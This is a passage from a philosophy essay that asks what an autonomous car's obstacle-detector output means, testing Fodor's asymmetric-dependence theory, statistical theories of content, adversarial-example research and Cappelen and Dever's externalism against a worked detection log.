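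According to the encyclopedia, this changes the problem without removing it. If dogs can trigger the symbol by many separate routes, they will still trigger it when any one route is cut. But if dogs looked and sounded different, they would no longer trigger the symbol, while a doggish image or a doggish sound still would. No basic cause then exists on which all the others depend, so the conditions give the symbol no content.

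The assumption of a single route is realistic for the detector, which has one camera and fixed weights and cannot learn about a crate from a neighbour. The number of possible pixel arrays is huge but finite, and the network is a complete procedure for deciding which of them are in the set. The list is therefore closed, and Fodor's reply doesn't apply. A car that combined its camera with radar would come slightly closer to his description, because the two signals have little in common apart from the object that produces them, but its list of routes would still not be open-ended.

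Fodor could object that "arrays that make the network fire make the network fire" is too empty to be a law, but each array also consists of particular pixel values, from which the network computes its output. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols*, a 2012 article in the journal *Organon F*, finds a difficulty here in Fodor's assumption about which properties are causally responsible when a perceiver's brain produces a symbol. Fodor's theory requires that being an obstacle be one of those properties. But the network would respond to a perfect photograph of a crate held in front of the camera just as it does to the crate.

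### A shadow and a crate that look the same

Suppose the shadow of a signpost and a low black crate produce the same pixels. The network must give the same output for both, so the dependence is mutual: engineers can't stop it from responding to one without stopping it from responding to the other. The encyclopedia's example is jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. If jadeite had lost its power to trigger someone's symbol for jade, nephrite would have lost it too, and vice versa. Neither mineral can therefore be the content on Fodor's conditions. Nor can jade in general, since breaking the link with either mineral would also break the link with jade.

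Fodor's proposal works better for the detector, because "obstacle" covers far more than the black crate. If the engineers make the network stop firing at the signpost's shadow, it will also stop firing at that crate, but it can still fire at lorries. If they make it stop firing at every obstacle, it will stop firing at the crate and therefore at the shadow. Fodor's asymmetry follows for a shadow that looks exactly like some obstacle, because the network gives the same output for the same pixels. Oddly, it follows only for such shadows. If a shadow differs even slightly from every obstacle, a network could in principle ignore all obstacles and still fire at the shadow, so whether the dependence holds is again an open question.

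No retraining could separate other pairs, such as "obstacle" and "near side of an obstacle", because every obstacle that the camera sees has a side facing the car, and every such side belongs to an obstacle. The philosopher Frances Egan makes a similar point in the comments on Gualtiero's undated blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*. She argues that whatever natural relation holds between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows, and that small adjustments to the existing theories won't help. Aizawa, in the same discussion, says that he knows of no major progress on this since 1993. The ambiguity matters little in the car, where braking for the near side of a lorry is braking for the lorry, but it shows that Fodor's conditions don't always yield a single answer.

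Fodor answered the case of XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks just like water, by appealing to the speaker's intentions. She intends "water" to apply only to the same kind of stuff as the samples around her. If she could distinguish the two liquids, she would stop calling XYZ "water" but still use the word for water, so her use of the word for XYZ depends on her use of it for water. The detector has no such intention, although its engineers do, since they would distinguish the shadow from the crate if they had a better camera. But appealing to the engineers' intention would make the detector's content derived from it.

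### Where the dependence comes from

Several critics in the 1990s, among them Seager, Wallis, and Adams and Aizawa, asked why asymmetric dependence should exist at all. A symbol in the brain is physically a neurochemical event, and one would expect different things to be able to cause it independently. It would be strange if foxes could cause it only because dogs could. Fodor could not explain this dependence by saying that the symbol means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, because he was trying to use the dependence to explain why the symbol means "dog".

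Fodor answered that his theory requires only that the dependence hold, whatever sustains it. Someone may be connected to dogs through her beliefs, through instruments or through what experts tell her. All of these involve meaning, but the theory's conditions refer only to laws and the dependence of one law on another. This answers the charge that the definition is circular, but it doesn't show that any asymmetric dependences exist that meaning did not create.

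The training of a neural network can explain why shadows trigger the symbol, and the explanation doesn't refer to what the symbol means. But it supports only a historical dependence, which Fodor's third condition excludes. Training adjusted the weights so that, say, sharp dark edges low in the image raise the score, because such edges were common in photographs labelled "obstacle". Some shadows have edges of this kind, so they trigger the symbol too. Historically, shadows trigger the symbol only because obstacles did, since without obstacles in the training images the network would not have come to respond to those edges. In the finished network, however, obstacles and shadows both trigger the symbol because they produce edges, and neither does so because the other does.

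The people who run the system could supply the missing asymmetry. If the detector stopped responding to obstacles, the manufacturer would withdraw it, and shadows would no longer trigger it either. If it stopped responding to shadows, the manufacturer would welcome the change and keep the detector in use. The dependence then runs in the right direction, and Fodor's reply seems to allow for it. But a recall takes weeks, whereas Fodor wanted the other links to break at once. The manufacturer would also order the recall only because it wanted an obstacle detector, so the dependence comes from the purpose people have given the symbol.

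### Patterns that people don't see

If the finished network relies on edges, obstacles trigger the symbol because of something they share with some shadows. People can see edges, but research on adversarial examples suggests that networks also rely on patterns people can't see. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that it looks unchanged, although a classifier now gives it a different label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations exploit patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary photographs, whereas many researchers had treated such cases as aberrations.

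They defined a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

which says that, on average, the number tends to agree in sign with the label. It is robustly useful if

E[min over permitted changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0,

so that it still predicts the label after an opponent has made the worst permitted change to each image. Useful but non-robust features predict the label in ordinary images but not after such changes. Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness. To a classifier, the team remarked, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other feature that predicts equally well.

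Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from non-robust features alone. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They first trained a ResNet-50, a common network design, in the usual way. For each training image, they then picked a new class and changed the pixels in 100 steps to make this network assign the image to that class. They kept the total change so small that the images looked almost identical to the originals. Finally, they relabelled each image with its new class, so a photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat".

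To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabeled. The team trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

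Guessing would get 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs right. The most surprising result is the 43.7 per cent in the last row. Under the fixed rule, every altered image of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people can see would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. This network did better because it had learned from the alterations.

As a control, the team repeated the procedure with alterations from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so the alterations should contain few of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2 per cent with random classes, which is still well above chance, and to 5.8 per cent with the fixed rule. In a comment that Ilyas and colleagues cite, Gabriel Goh found that some visible features leak into the images with random labels and account for a small part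 of the accuracy. The fixed-rule result is less open to this doubt, because visible features would have led the network away from the correct answer.

Other researchers have since replicated the effect and disputed its interpretation. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. They also showed each altered image to four further networks, which differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. An alteration that also changes these networks' answers probably uses a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the attacked network depends on a quirk of its weights, which the team call an adversarial bug. With very small alterations, many successful examples were bugs, but with larger ones almost none were. When the team trained networks on relabelled images designed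 to fool only the attacked network, accuracy was roughly chance, at 11.3 per cent with random classes and 7.8 per cent with the fixed rule. The image pattern of a detector is therefore likely to include both arrays with features that real obstacles tend to have and arrays that trigger this one network by accident.

Researchers also dispute how alien the useful patterns are. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, hypothesise that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers a partial explanation of the relabelling result. It argues that the alterations contain features that people can identify and that fit the new label. If so, an altered photograph of a dog labelled "cat" contains a few features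 of a cat, and the network learns about cats from those.

In a 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether the patterns are real features of the world that people fail to notice, or artefacts of the way networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, is produced inside the camera, but you can use it to work out roughly where the sun was. So we can't tell from a pattern's usefulness alone whether the network has found something on the road or something that arises only in its own processing.

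In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a feature which really belongs to the objects should be useful however one trains a network. They used another procedure from the 2019 paper to make one set of images containing mainly non-robust features and another containing mainly robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching different versions of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. On CIFAR-10, robust features retained at least 79.1 per cent of the accuracy that the same method achieved on the original images, whereas non-robust features retained as little as 30.7 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to a method of training. This makes them poor candidates for what obstacles have in common. But engineers typically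 train obstacle detectors with labels, and non-robust features worked well under that method, so they may still be much of what triggers the symbol.

These experiments could reverse Fodor's order if they showed that objects trigger a label only because of such a pattern, and that the pattern would trigger it even if the objects did not. The 2019 paper reports results that resemble the two tests on the detector, with unseen patterns in place of shadows. The ordinary network classified 95.3 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after the strongest alterations the team tried in that comparison, so the patterns in an ordinary network can override everything a person would go by. A network trained to resist the alterations correctly classified 90.8 per cent of unaltered images and 70.9 per cent of altered ones. Objects therefore still produced the right label when the network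 relied much less on the patterns. Conversely, in the relabelling experiment, the patterns produced the right label fairly often when the visible objects no longer predicted it.

Each link seems able to survive largely without the other, so the dependence Fodor describes does not seem to hold in either direction. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies compare separately trained networks, which may have different symbols with the same name. The experiments also used photographs of animals and everyday objects, and none tested a road detector. They do undermine the assumption that whatever a network detects in common among its obstacles must be what people see there.

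If the pattern turned out to be a fine texture on the surfaces of vehicles and crates, Fodor's conditions might select "surface with that texture" as the content, which is something on the road rather than in the image. The detector would then be correct when it fired at a plastic bag with the same texture, and it would make no error when it did not fire at a smooth crate.

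## Statistical proposals: the cause most strongly linked to the symbol

Fodor's conditions depend on what would happen if obstacles could no longer trigger the symbol, which nobody can learn from a log. Several later theories can be applied with little more than the frequencies in a log. They drop Dretske's requirement of certainty and hold that a symbol means whichever candidate cause has the strongest statistical link with it. Even that cause can be absent when the symbol occurs, so the symbol can be wrong. The theories differ in how they measure the strength of the link.

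### Success rates

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposed that a term in the language of thought refers to the kind of thing that causes it most efficiently. He measured efficiency by a kind's success rate, the number of times its members have caused the term divided by the number of times they have caused any term. Horses have a high success rate for "horse" because when a horse makes someone think of something, she nearly always thinks "horse". Their rate is high even though horses may cause only 5 per cent of her "horse" thoughts, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. A cow on a dark night may also make her think "horse", but cows usually make her think "cow", so their success rate for "horse" is low. The term therefore refers to horses, and applying it to the cow is a mistake.

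This explanation relies on her having a separate term for cows. The detector has no term for shadows, and Rupert doesn't count occasions when a thing causes no term. If "obstacle_ahead" is the detector's only term, this excludes the 50 missed obstacles, as well as the 400 shadows and 40 bags that produced no firing. Obstacles then caused the symbol 950 times out of 950, shadows 100 out of 100 and bags 60 out of 60, so all three have a success rate of 100 per cent. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, quote a clause Rupert added for ties. If several kinds have roughly equal success rates, well above all the others, the term refers to all of them. By this clause, "obstacle_ahead" means "obstacle or shadow or bag".

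If "obstacle_ahead" were the only term, every cause would have a success rate of 100 per cent. Treating the output 0 as a second term avoids this. This is reasonable, since the network computes a 0 just as it computes a 1, and the controller responds to both. The success rates for "obstacle_ahead" are then the shares in the log, which are 95 per cent for obstacles, 60 for bags and 20 for shadows. The second term also lowers the success rates of causes that are always present. Rupert points out that a person's heart contributes to every term she uses, so it has a low success rate for a term such as "object". Likewise, the camera's power supply contributes to all 10,000 outputs, so its success rate for "obstacle_ahead" is only 11.1 per cent.

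A further difficulty is that Rupert limits his theory to natural kinds. He defines these broadly, as any kinds that are useful in a successful science, provided the science isn't itself about meanings or thoughts. "Obstacle" is not such a kind, because whether a bag counts as one depends on what a car can safely drive through. "Object" might be. Rupert is willing to count it because physicists study how matter changes phase, and he suggests that his theory may apply to an infant's term for objects. In the log, "object" would cover obstacles and bags but not shadows, with a success rate of 91.8 per cent (1,010 firings in 1,100 frames). If it were the best natural kind available, the firings at bags would be true and those at shadows false.

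The restriction to natural kinds is useful to Rupert, though we could drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it immediately excludes contents such as "dog or fox on a dark night at a distance", because they aren't natural kinds. Without it, we would have to compare the statistics for every combination of causes.

Rupert's statistic, the success rate, measures how reliably the object produces the symbol, whereas Dretske was interested in how reliably the symbol indicates the object. Godfrey-Smith had argued that the usefulness of each depends on the consequences of error. An animal that loses little by attacking the wrong prey can tolerate many false alarms if it rarely misses a meal, but one whose prey resembles something deadly cannot. Rupert replied that this argument assumes a symbol automatically triggers a fixed response, whereas people normally think before they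 act. That may be a good reply for people, but a detector's signal goes straight to the brake controller. Engineers who set the detector's threshold have to weigh a missed lorry against a needless stop, so it isn't obvious why only one kind of reliability should determine what the symbol means.

### The highest statistical dependence

Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) holds that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián put the theory in two conditions. A symbol R represents S if

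Pr(R | S) > Pr(R | S′) for every other cause S′, and

Pr(S | R) > Pr(S | R′) for every other symbol R′.

The condition on other symbols separates general concepts from specific ones. A brain state for mammals may respond to dogs more readily than to any other animal, but if another state is a better sign that a dog is present, the mammal state doesn't represent dogs. For a detector whose only outputs are 1 and 0, "obstacle" easily meets this condition, because an obstacle is present in 85.6 per cent of frames where the output is 1 and only 0.6 per cent of frames where it is 0. Suppose the network had another symbol, "car_ahead", which only cars could trigger. Cars are also the most reliable trigger of "obstacle_ahead", so the condition on causes leaves "car" as its only possible content. The condition on other symbols then rules out "car", because "car_ahead" is a better sign of a car, so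 "obstacle_ahead" would represent nothing.

Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, developed a similar theory for groups of neurons. A group represents the set of causes on which its activity depends most when all viewing conditions are taken together. He required the causes to transfer energy to the neurons, which rules out coincidences such as a tower clock striking twelve when he goes to lunch in Montreal. He also excluded causes that are part of the system's own computations, since otherwise a brain state would usually represent the brain state that triggered it.

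According to Eliasmith, when someone mistakes a cat for a dog, her dog state depends most on this cat in the conditions of that moment, but most on dogs over all conditions. This difference makes it a case of misrepresentation. He considers whether the state might depend even more on "dogs or this cat" and answers that, over all conditions, this cat is more closely linked with her cat state. As in Rupert's theory, the answer depends on there being another symbol. If the detector's 0 counts as a symbol, shadows belong with it, because four in five produce a 0. But bags make the detector fire more often than not, so by the same reasoning they belong with "obstacle_ahead".

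### What the log selects

The table below applies five measures to the example log. X is the candidate content and B is the proposition that the symbol occurs. The ratio is Pr(B | X) divided by the base rate of firing, 0.111. According to Roche and Sober, Usher and Eliasmith use the logarithm of this ratio, which puts the candidates in the same order. The Pearson correlation is

r = [Pr(B and X) − Pr(B)Pr(X)] / √[Pr(B)(1 − Pr(B))Pr(X)(1 − Pr(X))].

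The last column gives mutual information as information theorists define it, which is an average over the four combinations of symbol present or absent and content present or absent.

| Candidate content | Pr(X given B) | Pr(B given X) | Ratio | Correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.539 | 0.997 | 8.98 | 0.71 | 0.214 |
| Obstacle | 0.856 | 0.95 | 8.56 | 0.89 | 0.358 |
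| Obstacle or bag | 0.910 | 0.918 | 8.27 | 0.90 | 0.379 |
| Obstacle or shadow or bag | 1 | 0.694 | 6.25 | 0.81 | 0.361 |
| Image pattern | 1 | 1 | 9.01 | 1 | 0.503 |

Leave aside the image pattern for now. The measures disagree about the other four candidates, and none of them selects "obstacle".

The probability of the content given the symbol favours broad contents, as in Fodor's argument, while the probability of the symbol given the content favours narrow ones. The rate for obstacles is an average of the rates for cars and for other obstacles, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. On this measure, and on the ratio, "obstacle_ahead" means "car". The 352 firings at crates and other obstacles are then errors, and the log contains 512 false alarms instead of 160. A content narrower than "car" could score even higher. If the two cars the detector missed were the only grey ones, "car that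 isn't grey" would score the maximum of 1.

Correlation looks more promising because it penalises a content both for being too broad and for being too narrow. "Obstacle" correlates clearly better with the symbol than either "car" or the full disjunction does. But "obstacle or bag" correlates slightly better still, at 0.903 against 0.890. With these figures, adding a small class to "obstacle" improves the correlation if the detector fires at more than about half of the class, and it fires at 60 of the 100 bags. If it fired at only 40, "obstacle" would have the higher correlation, at 0.900 against 0.892. So if a detector fires at 40 bags, all 40 firings are errors, but if a worse detector fires at 60, all 60 are correct, because its symbol now means "obstacle or bag". A theory meant to explain error should not count mistakes as correct uses simply because they become more common.

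Mutual information is also highest for "obstacle or bag", and it is slightly higher for the full disjunction than for "obstacle". The selected cause can change with the circumstances in which the counts are collected. For instance, in a published table for an aircraft's taxiing network, it differs between bright and dark conditions.

### Why the image beats the object

The image pattern occurs exactly when the symbol does, so it gets the highest possible score on every measure, though "obstacle or shadow or bag" ties with it on the first. This is partly a matter of definition. But Roche and Sober show that a proximate cause can score higher than the object even when the proximate cause is imperfectly correlated with the symbol.

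Their argument uses screening-off. If C is the proximate cause, it screens off X from the symbol:

Pr(B | C and X) = Pr(B | C), and Pr(B | not-C and X) = Pr(B | not-C).

When X is present, C either occurs or doesn't. Adding up the two possibilities gives

Pr(B | X) = Pr(C | X) · Pr(B | C) + Pr(not-C | X) · Pr(B | not-C).

The probability of the symbol given X is therefore a weighted average of its probability with C and its probability without C. Since C makes the symbol more likely, the probability with C is the higher of the two. The average falls short of it whenever X sometimes fails to produce C, so

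Pr(B | X) < Pr(B | C).

In the log, the image pattern occurs in 95 per cent of frames with an obstacle. The formula gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 for "obstacle" and 1 for the pattern. If a faulty output stage produces the symbol only 90 per cent of the time when the array fits the pattern, and 1 per cent of the time when it doesn't, "obstacle" scores 0.8555 and the pattern 0.9. "Obstacle" scores lower in both cases because an obstacle can affect the symbol only through the image.

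The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem for Rupert's theory. Whenever a dog makes someone think "dog", a sensory projection of the dog does too, so dogs can't be more efficient than their projections at causing the thought. The encyclopedia suggests that Rupert's best defence, perhaps his only one, is to deny that projections are natural kinds. This defence would exclude the image pattern as the content of the detector's output, because no science uses the set of arrays that happen to trigger one particular network, but it would also exclude "obstacle" for much the same reason.

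### Eight theories and 240 hybrids

Roche and Sober examined eight rules that determine content from probabilities and causal relations alone. Two of the rules are equivalent, because the symbol raises the probability of X exactly when X raises the probability of the symbol. The table below combines Roche and Sober's results with the verdicts on the example log. One favourable set of probabilities is enough for a "yes", so a rule can have a "yes" and still give the wrong answer on the log.

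| X is the content if | Can solve the disjunction problem? | Can solve the distality problem? | Choice among the four road contents | Choice with the image pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(X given B) = 1 | No | No | Obstacle or shadow or bag | Both that and the pattern |
| Pr(B given X) = 1 | Yes | No | None | Image pattern |
| The symbol raises the probability of X | Yes | No | All four | All five |
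| Pr(X given B) is highest | No | Yes | Obstacle or shadow or bag | None, because of a tie |
| Pr(B given X) is highest | Yes | No | Car | Image pattern |
| Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) is highest | Yes | No | Obstacle or shadow or bag | Image pattern |
| Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) is highest | Yes | No | Car | Image pattern |

No rule can solve both problems. Roche and Sober call solving both "the hard problem".

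Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, partly defend the rule requiring only that the symbol raise the probability of X. They point out that a belief can be false even if its content is whatever it correlates with positively. They also describe circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form a belief that X rather than a belief that X or Y. But in the log, the symbol correlates positively with all five candidates, so this rule gives it too many contents.

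Only the rule that selects the cause with the highest Pr(X | B) can solve the distality problem. In Roche and Sober's example, the probability given the symbol is 0.676 for X, 0.637 for the distal cause and 0.632 for the proximate cause. X has a higher probability than the proximate cause because it is more common and because the symbol often occurs without the proximate cause. Neither fact can make an obstacle more probable than the image pattern given a firing, because the detector never fires without an array in the pattern.

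Roche and Sober found that no combination of the seven basic rules solves both the disjunction problem and the distality problem, even though the rules have different weaknesses. They considered each of the 120 combinations of two or more rules twice, once requiring X to pass all its tests and once requiring X to pass at least one, which makes 240 hybrids. Requiring more tests doesn't help if X fails one of them. In the distality problem, for example, no hybrid that includes the highest Pr(B | X) among its required tests can select the object. If passing one test is enough, a rival that passes any of the tests also qualifies.

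A footnote in their paper complicates this result. The rules that select the highest value compare X with every "distinct" proposition, and the footnote defines "distinct" as logically independent. But several of the proofs compare X with "X or Y", which is not logically independent of X because X entails it.

If we follow the footnote literally, one hybrid solves both problems. It requires that the symbol raise the probability of X and that X have the highest probability given the symbol. In Roche and Sober's example for the disjunction problem, the symbol raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392. It lowers that of "X or Y" from 0.824 to 0.608, and that of Y from 0.649 to 0.216. X is therefore more probable than Y given the symbol, and under the footnote it doesn't have to be more probable than "X or Y". X also meets both requirements in their example for the distality problem. The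 proofs work if "distinct" means only "not equivalent", which is presumably what Roche and Sober intended. Even with the footnote's exception, this hybrid couldn't rule out the disjunction in the detector's case, because a firing raises the probability of "obstacle or shadow or bag" from 0.16 to 1.

### Three ways out

Roche and Sober consider three responses to their result. One is to weaken the rules so that each gives only a sufficient or only a necessary condition for content. A sufficient condition can't exclude any rival, and although a necessary condition can, the rules weakened in this way succeed and fail on the same problems as the originals.

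Another response is to use correlation or mutual information. A rule that selects the highest Pearson correlation can solve the disjunction problem, but screening-off again gives the proximate cause the higher score. A proposed rule based on mutual information first finds the set of alternatives about which the symbol carries the most information on average, then selects the member of that set with the highest ratio. This rule doesn't solve the distality problem because, by the data processing inequality, a symbol linked to X only through C can't carry more information about X than about C. The rule also tends to select narrow contents. Dividing a class never reduces the average, so the first step tends to separate cars from other obstacles, and the second step then selects "car".

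The response they find promising is to measure confirmation, the degree to which one proposition supports another, in a different way. They suggest choosing the X with the highest value of

Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)².

This formula can solve both problems, so no theorem rules out every purely probabilistic theory. But Roche and Sober admit that it looks strange, and they ask why the probabilities should be squared and not cubed. The formula also fails a harder version of the disjunction problem, in which both X and Y make the symbol more likely. The example log is such a case because the detector fires at 26.7 per cent of shadows and bags combined, against a base rate of 11.1 per cent. The formula gives 0.722 for "obstacle", 0.974 for "obstacle or shadow or bag" and 0.988 for the image pattern.

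Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, claims that another theory based on information solves the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. Information theorists usually measure an event's surprise as the logarithm of one divided by its probability. If surprise has that meaning here, the symbol reduces the surprise of each possible cause by the logarithm of that cause's ratio in the first table. The reduction is then larger for "car" than for "obstacle", and largest for the image pattern.

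### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián argue that no comparison of frequencies is enough to determine what a state represents. One of their examples is the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that 60 per cent of bees and 60 per cent of droneflies trigger a predator's warning state, and that droneflies are more common. Most occurrences of the state are then responses to droneflies. Bees might even evolve to look less like typical bees, so that droneflies trigger the state more reliably than bees do. Usher's theory would then imply that the state represents droneflies. But that would not explain why the predator avoids droneflies, which are good to eat.

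Rupert discussed a similar case, in which females of one species respond more readily to males of another species than to their own, at no great cost. He thought it was unclear which males the females' mental term should refer to. A harder case is a car with a dirty lens. Suppose the dirt reduces the detection rate to 50 per cent for every kind of obstacle except bags, for which it stays at 60 per cent. Drifting bags are then the most efficient cause of "obstacle_ahead", so on this theory braking for a lorry would be an error. Yet anyone investigating a crash would say that the detector had become bad at detecting obstacles, rather than fairly good at detecting bags.

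Redundancy is another problem for Usher's condition on other symbols, which implies that two symbols can't both represent the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián object that the brain often represents something twice. Manufacturers build in the same redundancy when they fit a second camera with its own detector. If an obstacle is present at 86 per cent of one detector's firings and 85 per cent of the other's, only the first detector's symbol can mean "obstacle". Allowing ties and near ties would help, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that a similar allowance for causes would make it impossible to distinguish an ambiguous symbol from one that is often wrong.

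They also doubt that Eliasmith can avoid the distality problem by excluding the system's own computations. Many philosophers define a computation as an operation on representations, so applying the exclusion would require already knowing which states are representations. The exclusion also rules out brain states that do represent other brain states, while leaving in external causes such as the light that reaches the eye. In the car, it might exclude the pixel array, as the network's input, but not the light entering the lens, which is still closer to the symbol than the crate is.

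A more general objection is that statistical links are very common. The temperature of the car's brake discs correlates with obstacles because the car brakes for them, but nobody would call it a false alarm when the discs heat up on a long descent. Frequencies might help determine what a representation represents, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that frequencies can't explain why something is a representation at all.

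Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding the notion of function. A state might have the function of representing a face even though it correlates better with earlier activity in the visual system. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, had argued that functions are unnecessary because statistical relations can account for misrepresentation. Artiga and Sebastián observe that if a state's function determines that it represents the distant object, even though it correlates better with something nearer, it is no longer clear what the statistics contribute. For the detector, the obvious source of such a function is the engineers who labelled the training images and connected the output to the brakes.

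## Does the engineer's label settle the meaning?

If the engineers supply the symbol's function, they could also supply its meaning. They named the output "obstacle_ahead", wrote down that a 1 stands for an obstacle in the car's path, and built a controller that brakes when it receives a 1. On this view, "obstacle_ahead" has derived content, as a stop sign does, and the disjunction problem never arises. The firing at the shadow was an error because it didn't meet the standard the engineers had set.

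This reply is hard to fault as far as it goes. It gives "obstacle" as the content, whereas every measure applied to the log gave something else. The output of a detector with a dirty lens still means "obstacle", even if the detector has become better at finding bags. It also doesn't matter that the symbol tracks the pixels more closely than the road, just as a fuel gauge is about fuel even though its reading tracks the current in its wire more closely than the level in the tank.

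But engineers can assign a meaning to any output, however unreliable. Suppose they had connected this output to a random number generator that produced a 1 in 11.1 per cent of frames, and had given it the same label. Over 10,000 frames like those in the log, we would expect about 111 correct firings and 999 false alarms, yet the symbol would mean what it means now. So the label can make a firing an error, but it isn't evidence of how well the network avoids errors. It also leaves much of what counts as an obstacle undecided.

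### What the annotators counted

The name "obstacle detector" doesn't determine whether a drifting bag counts as an obstacle, or whether a pigeon that will probably fly off does. The people who label the training images decide such cases one picture at a time. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, explains why the individual pictures matter. A basic network learns to map different regions of the space of possible inputs to different outputs. To a first approximation, the right output for one region can't be inferred from the right output for another. Training on a thousand correctly labelled lorries may therefore do very little to help the network classify bags.

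Suppose the annotators' written instructions are to mark anything solid in the lane, which includes bags. Working quickly, they mark only the bags that look heavy, which are 60 in every 100. The network then fires at 60 bags in 100 on the road, as in the log. A driver who takes an obstacle to be something worth braking for will count 60 false alarms. By the written instructions, those firings were correct and the detector missed the other 40 bags. If the labels set the standard, and the network has learned the annotators' habit exactly, it made no mistakes about bags. The engineers have to choose a standard, and they can choose any of these three.

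Labels are a poor final standard for what the output means because they can be wrong. An annotator who mistakes a shadow for a crate and marks it "obstacle" is expressing a false belief about the scene. The network's output therefore gets its content from people, through annotation, and the disjunction problem arises again for the annotator, because shadows sometimes trigger her concept of an obstacle too. This is Fodor's original problem about thought, which engineers can leave to philosophers.

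The distality problem also arises for labels, because annotators usually see the image and not the road. The teacher in Dretske's story, whose intentions seemed to determine the meaning, at least stood in front of the same birds as the child. An annotator who has only the picture can't tell the signpost's shadow from a black crate with the same pixels, so she must give both the same label or guess. Her labels record what looks like an obstacle to a person at a screen. Labeling actual obstacles requires other evidence, such as a radar reading or later frames in which the car drives over the shadow.

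### A credit score of 550

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a network whose output people readily take as a statement. In their example, Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage, and the bank rejects her as too great a risk because a program called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. The bank treats this number as a judgement about Lucie, which raises the question of what makes it one. SmartCredit's makers trained it on scores from human assessors, but nobody wrote a rule connecting the details of Lucie's life with risk.

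In the book, an imaginary sceptic called Alfred says that when the program produces a score for Lucie, it is really the programmer speaking. Taken literally, this can't be right, since the programmer has never heard of Lucie and has no opinion about her. But Alfred can make the weaker claim that a programmer could fix what an output means in general and let the machine apply it to Lucie, just as the maker of a thermometer can decide that a certain mark means 39 degrees without ever meeting the patient.

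Cappelen and Dever use the case of a perverse programmer to argue against this appeal to intentions. In the detector's case, an engineer might privately decide that "obstacle_ahead" means "giraffe ahead". Drivers and crash investigators would not then count the detector's firing at a lorry as an error. If people give the symbol its meaning, they do so through a shared practice of documents, tests and repairs, in which one engineer's private intention matters little. The content would still be derived, but it is less clear who assigned it, or when.

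Cappelen and Dever's own proposal builds on externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the history and surroundings of whoever uses it. In Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, someone first attaches a name to a person. Later speakers pick the name up from earlier ones, and so refer to the same person even if most of what they believe about him is false. This looks promising for a network, which may have no beliefs about anything. But Kripke was describing a human practice, in which people intend to use a name as they heard it used, and a network neither takes part in the initial naming nor has such intentions.

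For this reason, Cappelen and Dever consider existing externalist theories too anthropocentric and propose to abstract from the human details. A christening anchors a name to a person, and they look for a more general anchoring relation, of which christening would be just the human form. SmartCredit's output can then be about risk because of its causal history, even if SmartCredit intended nothing.

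For the detector, anchoring would presumably happen in training. The symbol would mean "obstacle" because photographs of obstacles shaped the weights that now produce it. This is more forgiving than Dretske's training period, since a few bad samples needn't spoil an anchoring. Kripke allowed that "gold" could refer to gold if almost all of the original samples were gold. However, samples of gold share a chemical nature, which determines what else counts as gold. Lorries, crates and fallen branches share only the fact that people don't want cars to hit them. It is hard to see how causal history alone could settle whether the next bag counts as an obstacle, unless that history includes the purposes of the people who sorted the photographs.

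Cappelen and Dever also need a way to choose among the possible generalisations of a human theory, and they appeal to knowledge maximization. Roughly, the right theory is the one on which interpretation yields the most knowledge. Applied to the log, this principle might not favour "obstacle". Someone who reads every firing as "obstacle" gets 950 true beliefs and 160 false ones, and if Dretske was right about the ball drawn from a bag, even the true ones may fall short of knowledge. If she reads every firing as "obstacle or shadow or bag", she gets 1,110 true beliefs, each less informative. Comparing the two readings requires weighing how much she learns against how often she is right, and the obvious weights come from what she wants to know, which for a driver is whether there is an obstacle.

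### Setting a state by hand

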